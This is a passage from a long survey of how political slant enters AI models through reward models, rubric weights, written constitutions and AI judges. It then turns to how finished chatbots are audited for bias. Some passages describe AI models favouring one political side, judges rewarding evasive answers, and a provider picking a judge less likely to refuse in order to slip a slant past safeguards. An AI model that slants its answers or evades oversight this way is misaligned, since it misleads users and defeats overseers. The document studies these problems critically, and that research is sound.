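*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used opinion surveys instead of pairs of partisan statements and got different results. Elle used seven open reward models to score the possible answers to 493 questions from Pew surveys of Americans, turned each question's scores into percentages, and measured how close these were to the answers of 60 demographic groups. The reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. They also matched people with incomes under $30,000 better than people with strong political ideologies.

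This seems hard to reconcile with the left lean that Fulay and colleagues found, especially since the two studies appear to share two reward models. Elle's measure may partly explain the conflict. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to every answer, the percentages are almost equal, and the model will seem to match whichever groups are most evenly divided. Such a model could still consistently score left-leaning answers slightly higher, and later training would amplify the difference. An auditor should therefore report both which side scores higher and how closely the scores match the public's answers.

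The overall match depended more on the reward model than on the demographic group. On PRISM, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But the groups ranked in a fairly similar order across models, so switching to a reward model with a better overall match may not help the worst-matched groups. Elle also tried three ways of telling the reward models in the prompt which group's opinions to represent, but most models matched the group better without these instructions. Elle collected most of this data in the third quarter of 2024, when the models were already fairly old.

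### When style carries a viewpoint

A reward model with no political preference can still shift a model's stances. Suppose a model supports some policy in half its answers, and uses a bulleted list in 70% of the supporting answers and 30% of the opposing ones. If the reward model adds 0.5 for a list and ignores everything else, then with β at 0.1, nearly all the trained model's answers will contain a list, and about 70% will support the policy. Searching the reward model for a political preference would find none, because the link between lists and support was already in the original model.

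Reward models exaggerate such preferences. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, heavier in jargon or more list-like, while trying to keep everything else the same. They showed both versions to people and to four reward models trained on the same popular dataset. In a sample of that dataset, when only one of two answers used jargon, annotators had picked it 54.4% of the time. The reward models favoured jargon much more strongly, and on the rewritten pairs they disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Overall, the five features had a mildly negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a clearly positive one with the reward models' choices (0.36).

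A reward model's treatment of doubt probably matters most for contested questions. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the then leader of a standard ranking, on mathematics and general knowledge questions. When a correct answer began by admitting that the writer was not entirely sure, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. If the same penalty applies to political questions, it would favour answers that commit to a position over answers that admit the evidence is mixed.

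Fein and colleagues also found that reward models gave higher or lower scores to text that resembled the writing of particular language models. If one developer's model has a recognisable style and a political lean, rewarding the style could also pass on the lean. The researchers did not test this.

Providers can correct a reward model in several ways. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the vaguer or wordier version was rejected. This reduced disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% and cut the average difference between how often people and reward models favoured the altered answers from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Performance on a general test hardly changed. Fein and colleagues instead found a direction in the reward model's internal activity that corresponded to an unwanted feature, such as hedging, and removed it without retraining. *Debiasing Reward Models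 via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes another internal correction to a finished reward model, aimed at formatting. Models trained using the corrected reward model were more truthful in three of four settings.

Corrections can also overshoot. In the study by Fein and colleagues, an older reward model favoured wordy answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, penalised correct answers for being long. Simple corrections worked for length, hedging and answer order, but sycophancy and the preference for particular models' styles were harder to correct. A preference for a political stance could well be hard to correct too, because it depends on an answer's meaning rather than a few recognisable words.

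An investigator can separate stance from style by writing each answer in several styles and scoring every version with the reward model. If one side scores higher in every style, the difference comes from the stance or from something closely tied to it, such as the facts each side tends to cite.

### Who decides what counts as neutral

When annotators share a preference, a provider has to decide whether it is a bias to remove or a sign of quality to reward. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) prove in *BA-DPO* that the provider cannot settle this from the judgements alone. Their method, bias-adjusted DPO, gives each annotator a number for how strongly they favour answers with some declared feature. Training estimates these numbers while adjusting the language model. This gives less influence to judgements that the annotator's bias would predict and more to judgements that go against it.

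One test of BA-DPO used a preference dataset whose answers ended with first names that suggest a woman or a man, and 60 simulated annotators who mostly favoured women's names. Models that had used both kinds of name about equally often used women's names about 96% of the time after ordinary DPO. BA-DPO removed 89% to 95% of this shift. When the names suggested a Black or a White person instead, it removed 81% to 93% of the shift. With real annotators who preferred long answers, it removed about half of the length that DPO had added.

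The method only removes features that the provider declares. When the team corrected for only one of the two name features, the other remained in the model. Correcting for one feature can also make another worse. An existing method that penalises length, used at its published strength, produced much shorter answers than ordinary DPO, but with more formatting.

The judgements show how biased each annotator is relative to the others, but not how much bias they all share. Suppose that, in pairs of equal quality, one group of annotators picks the supporting answer 73% of the time and another picks it 50% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, this means the first group scores the supporting answer 1 point higher than the alternative, and the second group scores the two equally. Every row of the table fits these choices equally well. The last column shows what a model that was evenly divided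 before training would do after training with β = 0.1.

| Value of support as such | First group's bias | Second group's bias | Share of supporting answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 99% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | over 99.9% |

Every row predicts exactly the same votes, so more annotators would not help, and someone has to choose a row. By default, BA-DPO keeps the feature as common as it was in the reference model, so it also keeps any slant that model already had. The provider can instead set a target, such as equal use of men's and women's names. An equal target makes sense for names, but not for questions that evidence can settle.

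In other methods, the neutral point is less explicit. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a reward that depends on where an answer falls between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. An answer in the middle earns 4 points, one slightly to either side earns 2, and one at either end earns 1. If both examples were further left, the middle would presumably be further left too, and the same reward would train the model toward that position.

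Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of a neutral point normative and recommend involving the people it affects. They have not yet tried their method on political stances, where a provider would also need a reliable way to tell which stance each answer takes. They suggest that a small set of judgements from annotators known to be unbiased could supply the missing reference point, but on abortion or immigration, someone would first have to decide which annotators count as unbiased.

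## Replacing annotators with written principles and an AI judge

A provider that doesn't want to depend on annotators' views can write down the principles it wants answers to follow and have a language model compare or grade answers against them. The provider then turns the AI judge's verdicts into preference pairs or uses them directly as rewards. The rest of the training can stay the same, so β and the model's starting point matter as much as before.

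### From crowdworkers to a constitution

Anthropic's early assistants often refused to answer controversial questions because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced these workers' judgements of harm with a model's. They gave a model trained only to be helpful prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, then had it criticise each answer in light of a principle and rewrite it. The model did this four times per prompt, each time with one of 16 principles drawn at random. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

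The new model then wrote two answers to each prompt. An AI judge received both answers and a randomly drawn principle, such as an instruction to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The probabilities it gave to the two options became the preference label. The team trained a reward model on the resulting 182,831 comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so 57% of the comparisons came from an AI judge.

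Crowdworkers rated the resulting model as more harmless than one trained on human judgements of harm, and it was almost never evasive. But the test favoured the new model, because the team told these crowdworkers to prefer thoughtful answers to evasive ones and had not told this to the people who supplied the older training data. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better instructions, which human annotators could also have followed.

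Each comparison used one of 16 principles, drawn at random, so a single sentence governed about 11,400 comparisons. The provider also decides how much the judge's verdicts count. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, and models trained on its verdicts gave more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. A 60% label affects the reward model in the same way as a 60/40 split among annotators.

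### Rules with weights

General principles leave a lot to the judge's interpretation. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, object that an instruction to choose the less harmful answer leaves the definition of harm to the model. At OpenAI, they divided the desired behaviour into simple statements about an answer, such as that it contains a short apology or criticises the user's values. The judge estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers added a weighted sum of these probabilities to the score from an ordinary reward model.

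The team labelled only 518 answers by hand, to refine the judge's instructions. A program then set the weights so that the total score ranked answers as the policy required, which took a couple of minutes on a laptop. In a human evaluation, the resulting model avoided unsafe content in 97% of its answers and needless refusals in 97%. A model trained on human safety judgements scored 100% on the first measure and 85% on the second. The human data had contained too few examples of bad refusals, and the team had to repair it after a first model refused every harmless request in their tests. The result is therefore stronger evidence that rules are easier to correct than human data, and weaker evidence that an AI judge has better judgement than people.

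Mu and colleagues also varied the judge while keeping the rules fixed. Larger judges matched the researchers' labels more often (94% for the largest, 44% for the smallest), and models trained with them refused fewer harmless requests. Two providers with identical written rules can therefore end up with different models if they use different judges.

Many recent methods use a separate rubric, or weighted checklist, for each prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), OpenAI models wrote 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from reference answers in medicine and science, and marked each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a system in which several leading models propose criteria and another step merges them. Such a system might train a model on a criterion that favours one side of a political question and that no person wrote.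 *Autorubric* (2026) reports that judging cost only about $12 for 50 training steps on some 320 prompts.

### How one weight can reverse the winner

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a common formula for turning a rubric into a reward. Desirable criteria have positive weights and undesirable ones have negative weights. The formula adds the absolute values of the weights for the desirable criteria an answer meets and the undesirable ones it avoids, then divides by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights to give a reward between 0 and 1.

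Suppose a user asks whether a city should introduce rent control, and the model writes one answer in favour and one against.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer in favour | Answer against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question directly | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains the effects on current tenants | 3 | Yes | No |
| Explains the effects on the supply of homes | 2 | No | Yes |
| Uses insulting language | −2 | No | No |

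The answer in favour of rent control earns 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 of 12 points, or 0.83, and the answer against earns 9 of 12, or 0.75. If the provider raises the weight for the supply of homes from 2 to 4, the answer in favour earns 10 of 14 points (0.71) and the answer against earns 11 of 14 (0.79). With β at 0.1, a model that supported rent control in half its answers before training would support it in 70% with the first set of weights and 33% with the second. Both sets look reasonable, and no criterion mentions a preferred policy.

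A mistaken verdict from the judge can matter more than a changed weight. If the judge overlooks the passage about tenants, the answer in favour falls to 0.58 under the original weights and loses by a wide margin. An answer that covers both tenants and supply would earn the full reward under either set of weights, so the slant may fade if the model learns to write such answers. The slant would persist if one side could easily meet a criterion, such as a requirement to mention a particular harm, and the other could not, so an investigator should look for such criteria.

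### Training on a whole specification

Some developers now train models on long documents that describe how the models should behave. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of separate principles with a much longer constitution because it believes models generalise better when they learn the reasons for a rule. Its model Claude uses the constitution to generate training material, including documents about the constitution, conversations where it might apply, suitable answers and rankings of possible answers. The same text can therefore influence both the examples a model imitates and the judgements it receives.

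*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a similar process in more detail, as used in a research experiment. First, Claude Opus 4.6 turned a constitution into documents describing its rules in various settings, and the researchers trained a model on them. Next, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote questions to which the rules applied, and an open OpenAI model answered them with the constitution in its input. The researchers kept the answers that followed the rules and removed the constitution from the input before training, so that the model would learn to behave as if the constitution were still there. Finally, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded new answers against the constitution, and the researchers used the grades as rewards.

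A slant in the Claude models could enter this process through the documents, the questions or the grades. According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), developers commonly divide a specification into separate values and generate many documents for each. The number of documents for each value could also slant the model. If a constitution asks for both frankness and balance, generating twice as many documents about frankness could shift the model toward taking sides without any change to the published text.

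### The judge's own slant

AI judges have many known biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites evidence that they favour longer answers and that fake references and rich formatting sway both AI judges and people. It also describes a test of six cognitive biases that found signs of bias in about 40% of comparisons. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases and found that even strong ones, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly susceptible to several. A provider can offset a preference for the first answer by showing each pair in both orders, but this doesn't correct a preference for one political side.

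*PoliticsBench* (2026) tested three AI judges, from xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, directly for political bias. Each judge scored a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced answer on a scale where positive numbers mean left. The average scores were 50 for the left-leaning answer, −62 for the right-leaning one and 15.5 for the balanced one. Judges like these could distinguish the two sides well enough to train a model toward either. But if a provider rewarded answers for scoring close to zero, an answer somewhat to the right of the balanced one would earn the highest reward. Because the test included only one balanced answer, it can't show whether the judges were wrong or the answer leaned slightly left.

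The three judges agreed closely, so replacing one with another would not have revealed the problem. Other tests have also found high agreement. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in international conflicts, the ranking of models and the main conclusions stayed the same when the Chinese model GLM-4.7 replaced Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of judgements of whether a pair of answers was even-handed, while human graders agreed on only 85% in a similar test. This consistency makes AI judges useful for training, but judges that share a slant will not produce the disagreement that might have exposed it.

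AI judges can also interpret the same word differently. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5's and Claude's ratings differed most on Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked. If a provider used such ratings as rewards, a model could learn to write a persuasive essay for one side and a polite evasion for the other.

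### What providers publish about contested topics

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules that call for balance on political questions. The wording has changed over time, and an AI judge could apply different versions differently. OpenAI's first Model Spec, published in 2024, listed "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind" as separate defaults. The 2025 revision used the heading "Seek the truth together" for a section that includes not steering users with an agenda. If a user believes the moon landing was faked, a judge given only the 2024 wording about changing minds might mark down a firm correction that a judge given only the 2025 heading would probably reward.

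OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes objectivity as a default that users and developers can override only with an explicit instruction. OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. As worded, this promise doesn't cover reward weights or the choice of judge. A provider that trained a slant into the model would instead break the rule on objectivity, and outsiders would find that violation harder to prove.

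In Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced perspectives on controversial topics by default, though businesses can switch this off, for example to provide one-sided material for debate practice. Anthropic also asks Claude to be wary of promoting its own views because it talks to so many people at once. But under the same document, deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy are a breach of honesty. An AI judge comparing answers about whether rent control works could therefore use the passage on balance to reward a survey of opinions, or the passage on honesty to reward a frank assessment of the evidence.

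Anthropic has also used reinforcement learning since early 2024 to reward answers that fit a set of written character traits, several of which concern politics. One describes the model as trying to answer so that nobody could identify it as either conservative or liberal. Another commits it to respecting "traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints" when discussing social change. A third lists abortion, gun control, immigration, political parties and social justice among the topics on which it should not take sides. The choice of topics matters here, as it does in the "culture war" list in OpenAI's 2023 guidelines.

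Training on the trait about respecting traditional values could bring a left-leaning model closer to the centre but move a balanced model to the right. An investigator therefore needs to know how the model answered before training, as well as how the trait is worded, to judge the trait's effect. Anthropic calls the process experimental and revises the traits regularly. Its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says the company still uses this training and reinforces it with a system prompt, so a test on Claude.ai measures the combined effect of both.

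If xAI gave an AI judge its leaked rule about when both sides of a debate have merit, the judge would face the same difficulty as the tutors on questions such as abortion.

Published rules also describe intended behaviour, which models may not follow. OpenAI acknowledges that training may lag behind a revised rule or teach behaviour that conflicts with it. *SpecEval* used AI judges to score 16 models against specifications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79% but scored lower on the rule against political manipulation. OpenAI's models did relatively well at presenting varied political opinions.

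### Changing the principles and measuring the model

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran the clearest experiment on the effect of different principles. With Anthropic, they asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants cast 38,252 votes, and 275 proposals remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and material they considered unsuitable.

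The researchers sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted. They scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it, and kept statements that scored at least 0.723. A statement with 90% support in one group and 60% in the other would score 0.54 and fail. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises the concern that such a process amounts to majority rule, but this method gives a sizeable minority considerable power to block a principle. It also tends to exclude principles that divide the public, which leaves the AI judge to settle the questions where a slant matters most.

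The team reworded the remaining statements as instructions to choose one answer over another, then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the public's principles and the other using Anthropic's standard ones. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public one put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility.

The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and scored about the same in language and mathematics. On a test based on American opinion surveys, the two models did not differ measurably in which political groups they resembled most, but the model trained on the public's principles matched every group 2 to 3 percentage points less well. Huang and colleagues attribute this to more frequent refusals to give an opinion, probably because of the principles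 on impartiality. It refused less often on factual controversies. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the evidence indicates the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer.

Changing about half the ideas in a constitution therefore affected when the model took a position more than which political side it resembled. Principles may still be able to move a model left or right. Neither constitution was written to favour a side, and the team generated the answer pairs for both models from the same prompts about harmful behaviour, so few may have differed in political stance. A stronger test would use pairs of opposing political answers, like those Bhatia and colleagues built, and have an AI judge mark them under different principles.

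Tracing a change in behaviour to a particular principle is also hard. *C3AI* (2025) cites earlier work in which a few general principles about the good of humanity made models fairly harmless, while specific ones gave finer control. But it notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any single principle in its constitution.

### Easier to read, easier to change

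Supporters of written principles argue that such principles make a provider's choices easier to inspect. Bai and colleagues point out that nobody can read tens of thousands of human judgements and summarise their combined effect, even when a company publishes them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* similarly argues that the public can understand and debate a list of principles more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers.

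The opposing concern is that a few people can now change a model with a few sentences. A provider that wants annotators to favour one side has to instruct many people, any of whom might object, apply the rule half-heartedly or show it to a journalist. xAI's instructions to its tutors reached the press in this way. Far fewer people need to see an AI judge's prompt. Anthropic describes a more general version of this danger in Claude's constitution, writing that people who seize power illegitimately have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and citizens, and that advanced AI could make that cooperation unnecessary.

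In response, Anthropic trains Claude to act as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help with illegitimate concentrations of power. This is a weak safeguard against slanted training, because two answers about rent control and a reasonable-sounding criterion give a judge little evidence of a slant. A provider can also choose a judge that is less likely to refuse, such as a model trained only to be helpful. Mu and colleagues used one for a legitimate reason, that it labelled prohibited content more precisely, but a provider could also use one to avoid objections.

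Internal review can replace some of the lost scrutiny. At OpenAI, any employee can comment on the Model Spec or propose changes, dozens have contributed text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Zvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, criticises Anthropic for not specifying who may change the constitution or who must approve a change. Neither company's process necessarily covers the judge's prompt, the weights or the worked examples. OpenAI says the Model Spec describes intended behaviour but not the details of how training produces it.

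Written principles help outsiders only if the provider publishes the ones it actually uses, the weight given to each, and the name of the judge. For an investigator with access to the provider's records, they are a clear improvement over guidelines for annotators, because an AI judge can regrade the same answers within hours, whereas testing a guideline for annotators requires two comparable groups of people. The investigator can remove one sentence or change one weight, count how many verdicts on contested topics reverse, and check whether the reversals favour one side. To test the judge itself, the investigator can give it pairs of equally well-argued answers from opposing sides. Comparing it with another company's judge is less reliable because both may have the same slant.

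## Testing a finished model and tracing a slant to its cause

A provider that has checked its annotators, reward model and principles still has to test the finished model, because training may not have had the intended effect. The test needs a standard for a neutral answer. Researchers and companies have proposed several, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### What neutral could mean

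*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a standard called "maximum equal approval", under which the best answer to a contested question is the one that as many people as possible on each side consider fair to their view, with the same percentage approving on both sides. Stray rejects the standard that a model should never change anyone's political opinion, because a model trained to meet it would learn to hide good arguments, or even lie, to stop people from changing their minds. Accuracy isn't enough either, since a writer can mislead readers with true facts.

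*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines this idea formally. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two sides' average approval of an answer, from 0 to 1. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest difference between s₁ and s₂.

The team tested this on 20 issues, such as abortion and gun control, with 7,434 American participants. They took ten prompts per issue from Reddit, ranging from strongly in favour to strongly against. Five models answered each prompt in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side. Participants stated their position on an issue, then rated an answer without knowing which model had written it.

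| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

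Grok's default answers were almost equally popular with both sides, but they reached the frontier on only one of the 20 issues. On the other 19, some other answer would have pleased one side more without pleasing the other less. A refusal that annoyed everyone equally would fail for the same reason. The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 issues, and each side's approval of it was only about 0.06 lower than for an answer that argued that side's case.

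Some people object to balance itself. Conservatives' approval on abortion fell by 26% when the answer included the other side, and one participant wrote that school vouchers do not have two sides. Stray and colleagues chose policy questions that depend on values, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. They reason that any definition of neutrality has to deal with unresolvable differences in values. They also found that a single left-right score hides differences between topics. Most models' default answers leaned liberal overall, but most were more popular with conservatives on school vouchers and hate speech.

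Anthropic's standard is that a model should treat mirrored requests equally. Its testers ask a model for, for example, an argument for Democratic healthcare policy and then one for Republican healthcare policy, and an AI judge checks whether the model answered both with equal willingness, detail and support. In November 2025, Anthropic ran 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts and Gemini and GPT-5 ran without one, so the conditions differed somewhat.

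OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models for five kinds of political bias: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's political language, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than another, and refusing political questions without good reason. The company wrote about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political angles each, and had GPT-5 score the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. GPT-4o scored up to 0.107 and o3 up to 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than those two. Emotionally charged liberal questions made the models less objective than charged conservative ones did.

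OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If one in a hundred responses were about politics, nearly 1% of those could be biased and the estimate would still be correct. The company left web search out of the test.

A team at Stanford and Dartmouth let users judge whether a model's answers are slanted. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) summarises 180,126 ratings in which 10,007 Americans compared anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They considered Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. Asking the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, particularly among Republicans.

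These standards gave different results for Grok in 2025. Hall, one of the researchers, reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that when the same team tested the models available in late summer, users rated Grok as the most left-leaning. A few months later, Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's test. Both results can be correct because users rated answers to open questions, such as whether the United States should abolish the death penalty, while Anthropic mostly measured whether the model helped both sides equally. A model could write equally good essays for and against the death penalty and still argue against it whenever someone asks what the country should do.

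The choice of judge may also contribute to the disagreement. Hall's team found that language models' ratings of slant often differ from the public's, and Hall argues that companies shouldn't use their own models to grade themselves. But the public's ratings measure perceptions, and a true answer can seem slanted to someone who believes otherwise. A provider that calls a model neutral should therefore say what standard it used, and an investigator should use more than one standard.

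### How one test's results depended on its prompt

*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, June 2026) reports on a Washington Post test of six models. The test used the Stanford and Dartmouth team's 30 questions but limited answers to 30 words. A reporter recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The shares in the table come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The last column gives the 95% range for a random sample of 30 answers, calculated with Wilson's formula, which stays reliable when shares are near 0% or 100%.

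| Model | Only left-leaning arguments | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 63–90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 52–83% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | 33–67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 27–61% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 25–58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 2–21% |

Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers, and Claude in 57%. Grok gave more purely right-leaning answers than any other model, but its purely left-leaning answers still outnumbered them. Even Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on conservative principles, leaned left more often than right.

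OpenAI could not replicate the findings, and Google could not reproduce Gemini's one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a replication that supports this objection. The replication began with the Post's method, produced similar results, and then relaxed the conditions one after another.

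| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Without any system prompt | 34% | 9% |
| Also without fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

The Post's system prompt contained no political instructions, but removing it more than halved GPT-5.5's share. The prompt limited the length and told the models not to give "the essay" a title, and the word "essay" may have encouraged them to argue for one side. The fringe questions included whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Opposing conquest counts as left-leaning only if supporting it is a normal right-leaning position. The replication kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

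An answer can include both sides and still favour one of them. AI judges checked the answers from the last row for any preference and found a left-leaning one in 73% of GPT-5.5's answers and 30% of Claude's. The word limit and fringe questions therefore exaggerated how one-sided the answers were, but GPT-5.5 still leaned left. Longer conversations can change the ranking. The company Vetto tested models in conversations of 26 to 30 messages and ranked Grok 4.3 first for neutrality and Gemini 3.1 Pro last.

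### How many answers a test needs

For a share p measured from n independent answers, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 30 answers and a share near 50%, the margin of error is 18 percentage points either way. The Post's test can therefore distinguish GPT-5.5 from Gemini, but cannot show whether Claude or Grok gives purely left-leaning answers more often. Asking each question five times, as the Post did to check its results, reduces the effect of randomness in a model's answers to those questions, but doesn't show how the model would answer others.

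Comparing two versions of a model takes many more answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real change from p₁ to p₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, an investigator needs about this many answers from each version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a change from 50% to 70% takes about 90 answers per model, one from 50% to 60% about 380, and one from 50% to 55% about 1,560. The answers should cover many questions, because 1,560 answers about rent control would measure only the model's stance on that issue.

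A very small majority among annotators could produce a change of this last size. If they picked the supporting answer 50.5% of the time, a reward model would learn to score it 0.02 higher. With β at 0.1, that lead takes an evenly divided model to 55% at the optimum. A provider could easily miss such a small majority in its data, and an outsider with 30 questions would almost certainly miss its effect.

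### Why an app and its model can give different results

IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes a test from October 2026 with a much larger sample. Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and governor. It used the companies' APIs, which let developers build the models into their own products, and demanded a single name without hedging. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT chose the Democrat in 97%. The two models chose the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races.

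With so many answers, the margin of error is two or three points. A district's politics apparently had little effect on the models' choices. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the same study, based on TechCrunch's reporting, GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

OpenAI replied that the researchers had used a developer interface and a prompt that explicitly required a recommendation, whereas ChatGPT declines to tell people how to vote. In the study, both companies' consumer apps did decline. Parikh later got recommendations from the apps with simple prompts, and these largely matched the original results. A forced choice can reveal which way a model leans, but not how strongly the lean affects its answers when it is free to describe both candidates.

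CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a Princeton audit of the answers ChatGPT gave 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races, just before the November midterms. A browser extension sent the same questions through each user's own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the answers from −3 (favouring Democrats) to +3 (favouring Republicans). ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

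Turning memory on moved answers slightly toward the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations, or a tenth of the typical spread in ratings. An investigator who tests a model through a personal account with memory on may therefore measure the effect of their own past conversations as well as the effect of training.

About a week after the election, the team repeated the audit with 167 users and put the questions in the past tense where appropriate. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports that ChatGPT now named a candidate as the better match in 34 of 616 answers, usually a Democrat. Half of these answers came with memory off, so personalisation was not the cause. The researchers could not tell whether the end of the election or the past tense caused the change. ChatGPT had also stopped citing Democracy Works, a nonprofit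 source of voting information that had appeared in 78% of its voting-advice answers before the election.

The results are preliminary, but they illustrate how restricting one kind of answer can hide a slant in others. Before the election, an investigator who only asked ChatGPT for voting advice would have found almost no recommendations to classify. But the judges rated answers to a set of repeated news questions −0.93 on average before the election and −0.92 after it. These averages may include the judges' own lean, though this matters less when comparing answers with and without memory, because the same judges rated both.

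### Tracing Grok's slant

The Brookings Institution gave seven chatbots political quizzes and found that only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted (*Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*). The tests published so far mostly point to causes other than xAI training Grok to lean right. Many people assume xAI did train it that way, because of this change and because Grok's owner has complained about its politics more publicly than any other chatbot's owner has. The leaked instructions to Grok's tutors seem to support that assumption.

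A model's slant can come from its system prompt. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that xAI told Grok in July 2025 to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and that users complained of a rightward tilt. Such complaints can't show whether any tilt came from the new prompt or from other changes made around the same time. The New York Times came closer to isolating the prompt's effect by asking Grok 41 political questions through the API with the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates.

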